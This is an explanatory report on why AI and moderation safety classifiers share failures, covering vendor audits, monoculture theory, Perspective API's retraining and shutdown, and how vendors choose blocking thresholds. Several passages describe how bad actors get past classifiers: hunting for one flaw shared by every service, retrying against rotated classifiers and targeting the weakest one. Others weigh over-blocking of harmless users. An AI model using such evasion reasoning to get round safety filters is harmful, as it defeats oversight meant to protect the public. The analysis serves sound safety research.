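Moderation services often return different verdicts on the same text, which may make the claims above hard to believe. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) documented these differences in *Lost in Moderation*, an audit of five commercial services that used five million queries sent during 2024. The table gives their results on two of the four test sets. One contains implicit hate speech, which demeans a group without using slurs, and much of its text is machine-written. The other contains longer comments written by people, with explicit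 hate.

| Service | Implicit: harmless text flagged | Implicit: hate missed | Explicit: harmless text flagged | Explicit: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.2% | 51.9% | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| Google Natural Language | 39.1% | 35.5% | 58.4% | 1.8% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 5.6% | 33.2% | 17.1% | 25.6% |
| Microsoft Content Moderator | 16.4% | 63.9% | 20.4% | 28.1% |
| Perspective API | 1.2% | 75.4% | 3.3% | 20.9% |

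(OpenAI's 33.2% may be a misprint. The accuracy that the audit gives for the same test implies a miss rate of about 54%.)

Google's service flagged 58.4% of the harmless explicit comments and Perspective flagged 3.3%, so the two disagreed on at least 55% of them. That much disagreement doesn't look like a monoculture. But every service missed about a third or more of the implicit hate, and all of them tended to flag slurs that the targeted group has reclaimed and replies that challenge hate speech.

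Hartmann and colleagues report no joint miss rates, but the separate rates imply a minimum. Perspective missed 75.4% of the implicit hate and Microsoft's service missed 63.9%. These add up to 139.3%, so at least 39.3% of it must have got past both, however different their methods. The figure would be about 48% if their misses were independent, and 63.9% if Perspective also missed everything that Microsoft's service missed. The audit doesn't show where in that range the actual figure falls, and some of the services have changed since 2024.

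In advertising, brand-safety vendors rate web pages so that companies can keep their ads away from unsuitable material. *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles* (Smith, Grossman and colleagues, 2026) collected news article ratings from three of these vendors, DoubleVerify, Integral Ad Science and Oracle. The three disagreed 41.57% of the time on articles they had all rated.

The 41.57% figure rests on 89 articles, all from the Forbes website. It is also higher than a figure for two vendors would be. When three vendors each choose between "safe" and "unsafe" and are not unanimous, exactly two of the three possible pairs disagree, so 41.57% corresponds to an average of about 28% per pair. That is fairly close to the 22.98% disagreement on 583 articles that only two vendors had rated.

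The vendors disagree partly because they define unsafe content differently. Oracle lists 10 categories, DoubleVerify 17 and Integral Ad Science 29, and a vendor that checks for more categories will flag more content. But the vendors also disagreed on categories they shared. In 27 of the 31 cases where at least one of two vendors flagged an article for hate speech, the other did not. Some ratings were plainly wrong, such as a high risk of drug content for an article about a Samsung phone. For most of the articles, however, Smith and colleagues had no correct rating to compare with, so their study measures disagreement between vendors but can't show when they missed the same unsafe content.

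### How classifiers can disagree and still share misses

When two classifiers disagree about a case, one of them is right, so a count of disagreements includes no cases that both missed.

Two classifiers can disagree often and still miss many of the same harmful items. Suppose a test set has 500 harmful and 500 harmless items. Each classifier misses 10% of the harmful items, and their misses have a correlation of ρ = 0.4. Both then miss the same 23 items, compared with 5 if their misses were independent, and they disagree on 54 other harmful items. Of the harmless items, the lenient classifier flags 25, and the strict one flags those 25 and another 150. They disagree on 204 of the 1,000 items, so a buyer who compared their verdicts would think them very different products. But nearly three-quarters of those disagreements are on harmless items and come from where each vendor set the threshold.

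In ordinary traffic, where perhaps one request in a thousand is harmful, almost all disagreement between two classifiers will be over harmless requests. To learn whether the second classifier catches harmful content that the first misses, a deployer has to run both on content already known to be harmful and count the items that both miss.

### Is it overlap if the case was simply hard?

Researchers can agree about the raw counts and still disagree about whether those counts show a monoculture. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the exam data that Kim and colleagues had used, asking how much two models' answers should coincide given that some questions are harder than others. After they adjusted for difficulty, most of the correlation shrank, and for some pairs it turned slightly negative.

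The earlier example of easy and hard requests shows how this can happen. The two classifiers' misses were independent within each group, but pooling the groups produced a correlation of 0.25. With the same data and correct arithmetic, an analyst would report a fair amount of excess correlation without adjusting for difficulty and none after adjusting for it.

Jo and colleagues then showed that the adjustment can hide a real monoculture, because the analyst has to infer which questions are hard from what the models get wrong. When the researchers looked only at OpenAI's models, the method attributed their shared mistakes to question difficulty, so the models seemed hardly correlated. The correlation appeared once the researchers added models from other developers, which got some of those questions right.

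Yang had the same problem with the judges. Difficulty accounted for 31.8% to 61.8% of their excess joint misses, depending on which other systems Yang used to measure difficulty and how Yang counted a miss. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) likewise found that layered safeguards around a language model did not fail independently and that case difficulty explained much of the overlap in their failures.

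If 3.25% of harmful requests get past both classifiers, the deployer's current exposure is the same whatever the cause of the overlap, but the cause affects which remedy will work. If the overlap comes from a common base model or common training data, a vendor with a different base model or different data should reduce it. If it comes from cases that are hard for every language model, adding more language models will do little, and the deployer needs a check that works in some other way.

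In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to programs that teams develop by deliberately different methods. They showed that this diversity lowers the chance of a simultaneous failure, because how difficult a case is depends partly on the method. For example, a threat in Polish may be hard for every classifier trained mostly on English, but it is no harder than any other threat for a moderator who reads Polish.

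## Who is harmed when everyone uses the same classifier?

A shared classifier does the most harm to people it wrongly blocks, because every other service that uses it will block them too. It can also be harder to get past for someone with a harmful request who needs only one service to allow it. Most of the theory behind these claims comes from research on hiring, where researchers fear that many employers will screen applicants with the same software. Some of that theory doesn't apply to safety classifiers, and some of it fits them better than it fits hiring.

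### Two firms and one hiring tool

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) presents the standard model. Two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value, which is the same for both firms but which neither can see. Each firm decides in advance whether to rank the candidates with its own evaluator, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives every user the same ranking. A firm chosen at random hires the top person on its list, and the other firm then hires the highest-ranked person still available on its own list.

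Suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0. An evaluator ranks the best one first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. (The rankings follow the Mallows model, in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by a fixed factor, here 0.5 for the evaluators and 0.46 for the algorithm.) The table gives the average value of the candidate a firm hires.

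| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both firms adopt it. Each then gets 1.236, but would have got 1.241 if both had kept their evaluators.

When both firms use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. If it used its own evaluator instead, it would get a fresh opinion and could often hire that evaluator's first choice. A firm that adopts the algorithm also becomes better at hiring the best candidate before its rival can, and it has no reason to consider the rival's loss.

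Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this trap exists whenever two conditions hold. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the first name on a list must still be worth more, on average, than the second. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the first firm's ranking is less accurate. In their proof, they improve the algorithm until a firm whose rival uses it would do equally well with the algorithm or its own evaluator. A firm using its own evaluator would do better still if its rival also went back to a weaker evaluator, so both firms would gain by giving up the algorithm. If the algorithm then improves slightly, each firm strictly prefers to use it, even though both would still do better without it.

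The loss is usually small. It was about 4% in one of Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, and in another, with three firms, the average value fell from 0.552 to 0.551. They also found that sharing the algorithm makes no difference in one widely used ranking model. Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) bound the loss in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*. However many firms and rankings there are, the best achievable total is at most twice what firms get when each chooses for itself, provided that every ranking is more likely than not to put any two candidates in the right order.

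This trap doesn't apply directly to safety classifiers, because it depends on firms competing for the same people, and one chatbot answering a question doesn't stop another from answering it. But deployers can similarly ignore harm to others. A company comparing two classifiers will look at the errors each would make in its own product, and it has little reason to ask whether the people it wrongly blocks could get an answer elsewhere.

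### Failed by every service

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) traces a different complaint, about those people, to Kathleen Creel and several co-authors. Creel and Deborah Hellman warned of "algorithmic leviathans". When one employer rejects an applicant for an odd reason, the damage is limited because the next employer will probably decide on other grounds. But if all employers use the same software, they will all reject the applicant for that reason, and the applicant may never find work.

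Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, turned this worry into a measurement. They call it a systemic failure when every decision-maker fails the same person, and they compare how often this happens with how often it would happen by chance:

H = P(all fail the same person) / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ),

where pᵢ is the failure rate of decision-maker i. A value of 1 means no more overlap than chance would produce. Two classifiers that each miss 10% of harmful requests, and both miss 4.6%, have an H of 4.6.

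They then tested whether shared training data raises H. They trained groups of models on either the same examples or separate examples from the same source, using datasets including German credit records and US census data. Average error rates were nearly identical either way, but models trained on the same examples were generally more likely to fail the same people. Sharing a base model had less consistent effects. On photographs of celebrities, the failures of models built from one base model overlapped less than those of models trained from scratch. In the census data, the overlap was much clearer for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that compares only group averages could miss people whom every model fails.

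Commercial machine learning services also tend to fail on the same cases. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compared three services at a time on eleven datasets covering sentiment, facial expressions and spoken commands. The number of cases that all three services got wrong was often about half the number that the best one got wrong. On one set of spoken digits, the best service got 21.7% wrong, and all three failed on the same 12.9%, compared with 2.7% if their errors had been independent. None of these services were safety classifiers, but several came from companies that also sell safety classifiers, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

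When one vendor's service improved, it did little for the people whom every service had failed. Only about 10% of the cases it newly got right were ones both competitors got wrong, although such cases made up 27% of those it could have fixed. Most of the benefit went to people who could already have switched to a service that worked for them.

Every classifier trained on the same data may fail some of the same people. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) asks whether one dataset can produce several accurate classifiers that rarely all fail the same person. If each classifier had its own independent data and failed a given person with probability q, then k of them would all fail that person with probability qᵏ, which shrinks quickly as k grows. Retraining on the same data with different random settings can also make shared failures rarer, but only when those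 settings caused the failures. It can't help people who are missing from the data.

If a group makes up a share p of the population, a random sample of n people contains none of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If one person in 10,000 belongs to the group, a sample of 10,000 people has a 37% chance of including no members, and a sample of 50,000 has a 0.7% chance. Because vendors' training data often overlap, a dialect that is missing from one vendor's data may well be missing from the others' too.

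### The defence: somebody has to go without

Hedden and Raghavan think the complaint about exclusion fails, at least for hiring. (Raghavan also co-wrote the original model.) If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will go without a job whether or not the employers share an algorithm. If the firms do share one, an applicant who narrowly loses at the first may rank highest among those left for the second.

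*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) found that when the number of places is fixed, a shared algorithm changes who gets them. In the paper's model, many firms with independent evaluations collectively hire almost exactly the best applicants, because a strong applicant whom one firm underrates will impress another. When the firms share one evaluation, it underrates some strong applicants, and every firm rejects them. However, every applicant who is hired gets their first choice of firm, so applicants as a whole can be better off.

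Sharing an algorithm also doesn't always make it more likely that an entire race or sex will be shut out. According to Hedden and Raghavan, if every available algorithm ranked all the members of some group last, a shared one would be certain to exclude a whole group. But if no algorithm were that biased, a shared one would be certain not to exclude a whole group, while several separate ones still might by accident. They add that discrimination could be easier to find with only one algorithm to examine.

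The argument about numbers depends on scarcity, but permission to use a chatbot is not scarce. Blocking the mother who asks about paracetamol doesn't free up an answer for someone else. Hedden and Raghavan concede that if firms hired everyone who scored above a fixed threshold, an applicant would be more likely to find a job when the firms used different algorithms. They consider this assumption strange for hiring, since it implies that using different algorithms creates jobs. But safety classifiers normally work this way, with each request passing or failing on its own score regardless of how many others have passed.

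Their closest example is film awards. Every jury can choose the same actor, so if all juries used one ranking, fewer actors would win anything. They expect competition to soften this, because nobody would watch the later ceremonies if the winners were always the same. A chatbot company could likewise try to win over people whom its rivals wrongly block by setting a more lenient threshold, but that would also attract people whom its rivals rightly block.

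Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously another objection, that a shared system may stop learning. In their simulations, people repeatedly chose between two options of unknown quality, always taking the one that had looked better so far. When everyone shared the same information, an unlucky start could make them all abandon the better option permanently. Separate groups identified the better option more often. A similar problem could arise if every chatbot blocked the same kind of medical question, since nobody would see what happens when a chatbot answers it. Hedden and Raghavan note that a little deliberate experimentation can fix this. A vendor could experiment by having people review a sample of blocked requests.

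### Ten services

Suppose there are ten chatbots, and each one's classifier has a 10% chance of misjudging any given request, whether harmless or harmful. (This error rate is high for harmless requests, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.) If all ten share a classifier, they make the same errors. A harmless user then has a 10% chance of being blocked by all ten, and a bad actor has a 10% chance of getting a harmful request past at least one, in which case it gets past all ten.

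If ten classifiers each err 10% of the time, independently of one another, the probability that all ten wrongly block a harmless user is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. The probability that at least one wrongly allows a bad actor through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

Real classifiers fall between these extremes. The earlier mixture of easy and hard requests, with error rates of 5% and 55%, is one intermediate case, and its average error rate is also 10%.

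| Classifiers at the ten services | Harmless user blocked by all ten | Bad actor gets past at least one |
|---|---|---|
| One shared classifier | 10% | 10% |
| Separate, but some requests are hard for all | 0.025% | 46% |
| Separate and independent | 0.00000001% | 65% |

When errors overlap, the harmless user's chance of being shut out is about 2.5 million times higher than with full independence, though still only 1 in 4,000. The bad actor's chance of success falls only from 65% to 46%. This much overlap can therefore remove most of the mathematical benefit to harmless users while leaving bad actors most of their chance of success.

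Few harmless users will try ten chatbots. With independent classifiers, a user who gives up after two has a 1% chance of getting no answer, so most of the practical benefit comes from having a second chatbot to try. A determined bad actor has more reason to keep going. Under every arrangement in the table, an average of one service in ten wrongly blocks the harmless user. Using different classifiers spreads those blocks across more people, which helps because being blocked by one chatbot out of ten is a nuisance, but a parent blocked by all ten may get no answer.

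The bad actor's advantage resembles the problem described in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). When several well-meaning agents can each take a step that affects everyone, and each relies on its own judgement, somebody will take the step more often than is best. Ten careful companies that each decide whether to answer a dangerous question are in a similar position. To bring the bad actor's chance back to 10% with independent classifiers, every company would have to cut its miss rate from 10% to about 1%. If they did so by lowering their thresholds, they would block more harmless users.

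### When sharing helps the bad actor

The bad actor in this example needs only one service. That fits someone who wants instructions for making a nerve agent, because a second copy adds little, but a scam or a video of an attack does more damage on ten platforms than on one.

On average, a harmful post gets past one of the ten services whether they share a classifier or not. If the damage simply adds up from platform to platform, the expected total is therefore the same. If a campaign succeeds only when it reaches several platforms, sharing soon becomes worse:

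| Services the bad actor needs | Success with a shared classifier | Success with independent classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 10% | 65% |
| At least two | 10% | 26% |
| At least three | 10% | 7% |
| All ten | 10% | 0.00000001% |

So far we have assumed a fixed error rate, but attackers can raise it by searching for flaws, and they gain more from a flaw that works everywhere. Suppose it costs a fraudster $5,000 to find a way past any one classifier, and access to each service is worth $1,000. The search loses money if ten services use separate classifiers, but if they all share one, a single flaw gives the fraudster access worth $10,000. Farmers face the same problem when they all plant one crop, since a single disease can destroy all of it. Kleinberg and Raghavan note that computer security researchers have long used this comparison.

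A bad actor who would pay $10,000 for access to any one service will look for a way past the classifier whether services share one or use separate ones, and separate classifiers let that person attack the weakest. Hedden and Raghavan make a similar point about job applicants, who may find it easier to game one firm's algorithm than to become better candidates for all of them. A shared classifier also lets deployers pool the money they spend on defence, and one repair protects them all.

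Whether separate classifiers or a shared one is safer depends on the harm. Separate classifiers look better against mass fraud, spam and coordinated harassment. For rare requests where a single answer could be catastrophic, a good shared classifier looks better, provided its owner finds flaws before attackers do.

### Combining classifiers

Hedden and Raghavan's other main defence of monoculture is that one algorithm can combine many. In the hiring model, a shared algorithm could give each candidate the highest or the average of the scores that the separate algorithms would have given. In simulated markets with 1,000 candidates, the shared average chose the best people, separate algorithms did almost as well, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worse. A combined algorithm bases every decision on all the firms' information instead of just one firm's.

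The gain could be even larger for safety classifiers. Suppose all ten chatbots let the ten independent classifiers vote on each request and settle ties by a coin toss. The vote would be wrong about 0.09% of the time, so a harmless user would have that chance of being refused by all ten chatbots. The bad actor would have the same chance of getting past any of them, compared with 65% when each chatbot used one of the ten classifiers alone.

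But in the mixture of easy and hard requests, each classifier gets most of the hard ones wrong, so the vote usually will too. The combined error rate is then about 6%, and the errors fall on the same requests at every service. Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that combining is always practical, because somebody has to collect the data and build the models. Safety vendors have already built theirs, so the main difficulties would be running ten classifiers on every request and persuading competitors to take part. If services bought the vote from one supplier, they would also risk a shared outage again.

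### Several classifiers inside one company

When companies use different classifiers, a user gets through if any company's classifier allows the request. This variety across companies tends to help everyone who wants to get through, harmless or not. A single company can also check each request with several classifiers and decide how to combine their verdicts. A cautious company will block a request if any classifier objects, which makes it harder for all users to get through.

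In the next table, each company uses either one classifier or two, and each classifier errs independently 10% of the time. Companies with two block a request if either classifier flags it.

| Arrangement | Harmless user blocked by a given service | Harmless user blocked by all ten | Bad actor gets past at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same classifier everywhere | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| A different classifier at each company | 10% | 1 in 10 billion | 65% |
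| Same two classifiers everywhere | 19% | 19% | 1% |
| Two different classifiers at each company | 19% | 1 in 16 million | 9.6% |

If every company added the same second classifier, a harmless user's chance of being shut out everywhere would almost double. A later section considers a rule requiring each company to use two classifiers, which could have this effect if they all bought from the same two vendors.

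Using two different classifiers at each company works well only if the errors of all twenty classifiers are unrelated. With the same mixture of easy and hard requests as before, a harmless user has about a 1% chance of being blocked everywhere, and a bad actor has about a 12% chance of getting past at least one service. For people willing to try several services, that still compares well with one shared classifier. Anyone who tries only one chatbot is worse off, since each service now wrongly blocks about 17% of harmless requests instead of 10%.

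A company could also rotate among several classifiers. Hedden and Raghavan report that Creel's preferred remedy for exclusion in hiring is for each firm to add some randomness to its decisions, so that no applicant is rejected everywhere for the same reason. A chatbot company could do this by sending each attempt to a different classifier, which would give a wrongly blocked user a real chance on the second try. But a bad actor could also try again. Unless the company limited retries, ten attempts at one such chatbot would give the same 65% chance of getting through as one attempt at each of ten chatbots.

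## What happened when many relied on one toxicity classifier?

Perspective API is the best-documented case of many organisations depending on one safety classifier. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched it in 2017 as a free service. Large publishers and more than 200 research papers used it, and Jigsaw will shut it down on December 31, 2026. Most of the known harm fell on researchers, whose results shifted when Jigsaw retrained the classifier and who will soon be unable to recheck those results. There is much less evidence about harm to people who posted comments.

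The classifier gives a short text a score between 0 and 1 for toxicity. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive people out of a discussion. The classifier also separately scores severe toxicity, insults, threats, profanity and attacks on identity.

### Why so many chose it

Perspective was processing 500 million requests a day by February 2021, according to Jigsaw (2021). The New York Times used it to sort comments for its moderators, and the gaming platform FACEIT used it to warn or ban players. VentureBeat also listed the comment service Disqus as a user.

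Some publishers could use Perspective through other companies' software. Nearly 50 newsrooms in 11 countries were using Coral, a commenting system, by the time it moved from Mozilla to Vox Media, according to Mozilla's *The Coral Project is Moving to Vox Media*. Newsrooms could turn on a Perspective plug-in with a default threshold of 0.8 (The Coral Project, *Toxic Comments*). Those that turned it on and kept the default used the same classifier with the same threshold.

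Many relied on Perspective largely because it was free and convenient. It answered in about a tenth of a second, returned a simple number, and eventually covered 18 languages. It also carried Google's name, had grown out of work with Wikimedia, and had the Times as a customer. Jigsaw published more about its models than most commercial vendors do and released datasets that researchers could use.

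Users knew the classifier made mistakes. The Coral Project (2017) acknowledged "truly troubling false positives" in the early version and thought it far from ready to make decisions without people. Coral still adopted it to pick out comments for a moderator to check. That was a sensible choice for one newsroom, and many others could make it for the same reasons.

Researchers also relied on Perspective because well-known benchmarks used it, and results from another classifier, even a more accurate one, could not be compared with earlier results. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) argues that Perspective became the standard for this reason rather than because it was the best tool. Quality may still have played a part, since the paper also reports that Perspective beat academic models at detecting hate speech in realistic tests, though it did poorly in absolute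 terms.

### What 241 papers used it for

Hartmann and colleagues searched three databases for research involving Perspective, and followed citations to find a few more papers. They sorted the 241 papers they found by use:

| Use | Papers |
|---|---|
| Testing Perspective against other classifiers or human labels | 83 |
| Measuring the toxicity of language models' output, or finding prompts that provoke it | 61 |
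| Measuring online discussion in social science | 50 |
| Filtering the data used to train language models | 29 |
| Criticising Perspective itself | 18 |

The middle three rows matter most here because those 140 papers used Perspective as their measuring instrument, so its errors passed into their results. The true number is probably higher, because the team could not obtain 57 of the papers it wanted to read. Most of the papers it read and excluded had used Jigsaw's public datasets but not the classifier, so Jigsaw's labels were used more widely than its scores.

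Some researchers also used Perspective's scores to measure things other than toxicity. One study that Hartmann and colleagues cite compared Perspective with human judgements of incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress. Perspective's combined score for precision and recall was at most 0.33 out of 1 at any threshold the researchers chose.

The scores are also easy to misread as probabilities. Jigsaw scaled them to a dataset in which half the texts were toxic. If a score of 0.9 meant a 90% chance of toxicity in that dataset, the odds would be 9 to 1. On a site where only one comment in 100 is toxic, the starting odds are 1 to 99 instead of even, so the same score would mean odds of 9 to 99, or a chance of about 8%.

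### Scores that changed without notice

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time and told users that it could not announce every change. Users could not go back to an earlier version. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of retraining by rescoring old texts.

Pozzobon and colleagues began with RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentences from the web. Its creators split each sentence in two so that researchers could give a language model the first half, the prompt, and see whether it continued with something toxic. They had scored everything with Perspective by September 2020. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts in February 2023, about 10,000 had changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 from non-toxic to toxic. The paper reports a 49% fall in toxic prompts, but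 its counts, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give 46%.

For a deployer, such a change has the same effect as a new threshold. In the original set, about 25,000 whole sentences scored 0.75 or more, but only about 5,200 scored that high with the later version. A website that blocked at 0.75 would have blocked about a fifth as many of these sentences in 2023 as in 2020 without changing its settings. The fall in blocked text was probably smaller in ordinary traffic, because the set drew equal numbers of sentences from each quarter of the old scale and so contained an unusually large share of text that the old version had scored too high.

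Many of the changes to Perspective were improvements. In 2020 it gave a toxicity score of 0.87 to a prompt that began by introducing Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club. In 2023 it scored the same prompt 0.01. Several prompts with disguised swear words moved from low scores to high ones. Freezing the 2020 version would have preserved those mistakes. The damage came from changing the classifier without a version number, which led researchers to unknowingly compare old scores with new ones.

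HELM, a Stanford benchmark that ranked 37 language models, scored each model's output for toxicity when the model joined and then kept the result. In April 2023 Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the output at once. Although the benchmark was only about six months old, 13 models got a different result on the main toxicity measure, which led to 24 changes in rank. One OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd because the share of its output that counted as toxic fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. But the least toxic models hardly moved, so a buyer looking for the safest model would probably have made much the same choice.

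Retraining can also make a new safety method look better than it is. Researchers often score their own method's output but copy the scores of older methods from earlier papers. If the classifier has become more lenient in the meantime, a new method that works no better than the older ones will still get a better score. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the output of UDDIA, a technique for making language models less toxic, only months after its developers published their results. Its main toxicity figure fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. The older methods' figures fell too, and UDDIA compared less favorably with most of them than it had at publication.

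### One tool as both filter and judge

Before training their language models, some developers used Perspective to remove text that it scored as toxic. After training, some used it to measure how toxic the models' answers were. Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering at Jigsaw, named Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that had used it for these purposes, according to Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023).

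When a developer uses Perspective both to filter training data and to test models, the test does not reveal the filter's mistakes. Hartmann and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that Perspective flagged African-American English too often. Suppose it wrongly flags 10% of harmless sentences in a dialect and 1% of harmless sentences in standard English. A developer who filters with it removes a tenth of the harmless dialect text, and the model learns less of the dialect. The developer then uses Perspective to compare two models that give only harmless answers. One answers in the dialect and gets a toxicity rate of 10%. The other has lost the dialect because of the filtering, so it answers in standard English and gets a better score of 1%.

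This is the most extreme form of correlated failure, because the filter and the test use the same classifier and threshold and so make identical errors. Testing with a different classifier, or having people label a sample of answers, might have revealed the filter's errors.

Hartmann and colleagues also found the loop in research on classifiers. Some researchers trained a new classifier on Perspective's scores, then tested it on benchmarks that Perspective had labelled, so a classifier that copied Perspective's errors would score well. The review documents this circular use but does not measure how much worse the resulting models were.

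### Biases that nobody could explain

Outsiders could measure Perspective's biases by sending it texts and comparing the scores. Jigsaw found in its own early tests that harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Later researchers found that Perspective rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. An abusive word in Hindi scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

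Finding the cause was harder, because Jigsaw did not document who had labelled the training data or how. Depending on the cause, Jigsaw could recruit different labellers, rewrite their instructions, or add more Hindi text to the training data, but nobody outside the company could tell which of these would work.

The part of the labelling scheme that Jigsaw published is looser than its public definition of toxicity. Under the definition, a toxic comment must be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and also likely to make people leave. The scheme let labellers mark a comment as toxic if either was true. Friendly swearing can easily count as rude without being likely to make anyone leave.

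These failures don't show that Perspective is worse than its rivals. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the failures are well known partly because Jigsaw published its own bias tests, and that closed competitors have faced no comparable scrutiny.

### What the closure takes away

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says AI has advanced and demand for such a standalone tool has fallen. Jigsaw will not help users migrate, but they have had most of a year to prepare, since users of the forum software Discourse were already discussing the closure in January 2026.

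Researchers were already unable to rerun a 2021 study on the 2021 version of the classifier, and after December they will be unable to rerun it on any version. They will also be unable to score a new language model's output and compare it with older models on the same scale.

To preserve some of Perspective's output, Hartmann and colleagues collected its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets between May and August 2026. Developers of new classifiers can compare their own scores with these, but the archive covers only those texts and only the classifier's last months. Hartmann and colleagues have also asked Jigsaw to release the models and the labelling guidelines. Meta's 2022 transfer of Dynabench, a platform for testing AI models, to the nonprofit MLCommons is a precedent for handing over a research tool instead of closing it.

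### What is known about commenters

Most of the evidence on how Perspective performed on publishers' sites comes from Jigsaw's own publicity. The Times was able to open about a third more articles to comments. FACEIT reported a 20% fall in toxic messages, and the Portuguese publisher Cofina cut human moderation by 60%. These are partners' success stories, but they describe a real benefit, because some of those comment sections might have stayed closed without a free classifier.

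The main worry in the previous section was that a shared classifier could block the same person everywhere. Somebody who wrote in a dialect that Perspective misclassified could have had trouble posting on many news sites at once. The review by Hartmann and colleagues is about research and does not measure how often that happened. Measuring it would require following the same commenters, or at least the same comments, across several publishers.

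Human review probably limited the harm. Coral warned commenters whose text scored above the threshold and let them edit it once. If the new version still scored too high, a moderator decided whether to publish it. A false positive therefore usually delayed a comment rather than blocking it, unless the moderators simply followed the score. FACEIT's players could appeal to a person, but only after the warning or ban.

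### Where users are going

Perspective's users do not seem to be converging on a single replacement, though most of the evidence comes from companies with something to sell. Discourse is directing its customers to inexpensive AI models that it includes in every hosting plan, and it lets each forum define toxicity in its own words. Forums can also use other models, and the hosting firm Communiteq has published a guide to using one from the French company Mistral (Communiteq's *Using an EU-based LLM for AI-Powered Content Moderation in Discourse*). OpenWeb, which Jigsaw once presented as a showcase customer, has built its own moderation system.

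Other replacements do depend on one free service. Vettly's *Perspective API shutting down in 2026* advertises a substitute that runs on OpenAI's free classifier. According to GraphComment's *AI Comment Moderation Is Changing WordPress in 2026*, several WordPress plug-ins send comments to outside providers such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and moderation stops if the provider's service goes down. ExtraLenses' *Perspective API shuts down December 31, 2026* instead advertises a substitute that runs on a site's own machines.

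OpenAI's service is free, easy to connect and backed by a famous company, the same features that drew people to Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues note that it could also be retrained without notice, as Perspective could. Moving to general language models spreads the risk in one respect, since two forums with different definitions of toxicity will not block all the same posts. But if both use the same model, they still share its outages and probably many of its errors.

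Jigsaw's labels will also remain in use after its classifier is gone. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw released for three public competitions. Discourse tried Detoxify and found that it flagged too much on more relaxed forums. Discourse then tested Llama Guard and ShieldGemma as possible replacements, using data from the first competition, so the models still scored higher when they agreed with Jigsaw's labellers.

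## Do vendors gain more from missing harm or from blocking too much?

Vendors gain more from whichever error their customers and regulators are less likely to notice. That is usually missing harm, because wrongly blocked users complain and people who get harmful content past a filter don't. After a publicised failure, vendors gain more from blocking too much. Anthropic's launch of Claude Fable 5 in 2026 shows both pressures.

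### The cheapest threshold

Suppose a classifier estimates that a request has a probability p of being harmful. Blocking it is a mistake only if it is harmless, so the expected cost of blocking is (1 − p) × cFP, where cFP is the cost of a false positive. Allowing it is a mistake only if it is harmful, so the expected cost of allowing it is p × cFN, where cFN is the cost of a miss. Blocking is cheaper when

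p > cFP / (cFP + cFN).

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a more general version in which correct decisions can also cause losses. If a miss does society 99 times as much harm as a false positive, blocking every request with more than a 1% chance of being harmful minimizes expected harm, even though many of the blocked requests will be harmless. Elkan compares this to a bank that sensibly declines a large card payment even though the payment is probably legitimate.

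The best blocking threshold depends only on the ratio of the loss from a miss to the loss from a false positive. A vendor that bore a tenth of each loss would choose the same threshold as society, though it would have less reason to pay for a better classifier. Its threshold differs from society's when it bears a larger share of one loss than of the other. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false positive for society but only 9 times as bad for the vendor, the vendor will block content when the probability of harm exceeds 10% instead of 1%.

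Suppose 1,000 requests each have a 5% chance of being harmful, and each false positive is a one-unit loss for both the vendor and society. Blocking all the requests means a loss of 950 units for each. Allowing them all lets through about 50 harmful requests, for a loss of 450 units to the vendor and 4,950 to society. Compared with blocking, allowing the requests leaves the vendor 500 units better off and society 4,000 units worse off.

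A vendor's blocking threshold can also be too low. If a miss hurts the vendor 999 times as much as a false positive, perhaps because it fears a scandal, it will block any request with more than a 0.1% chance of being harmful. People whose requests fall between 0.1% and 1% then lose answers they should have had.

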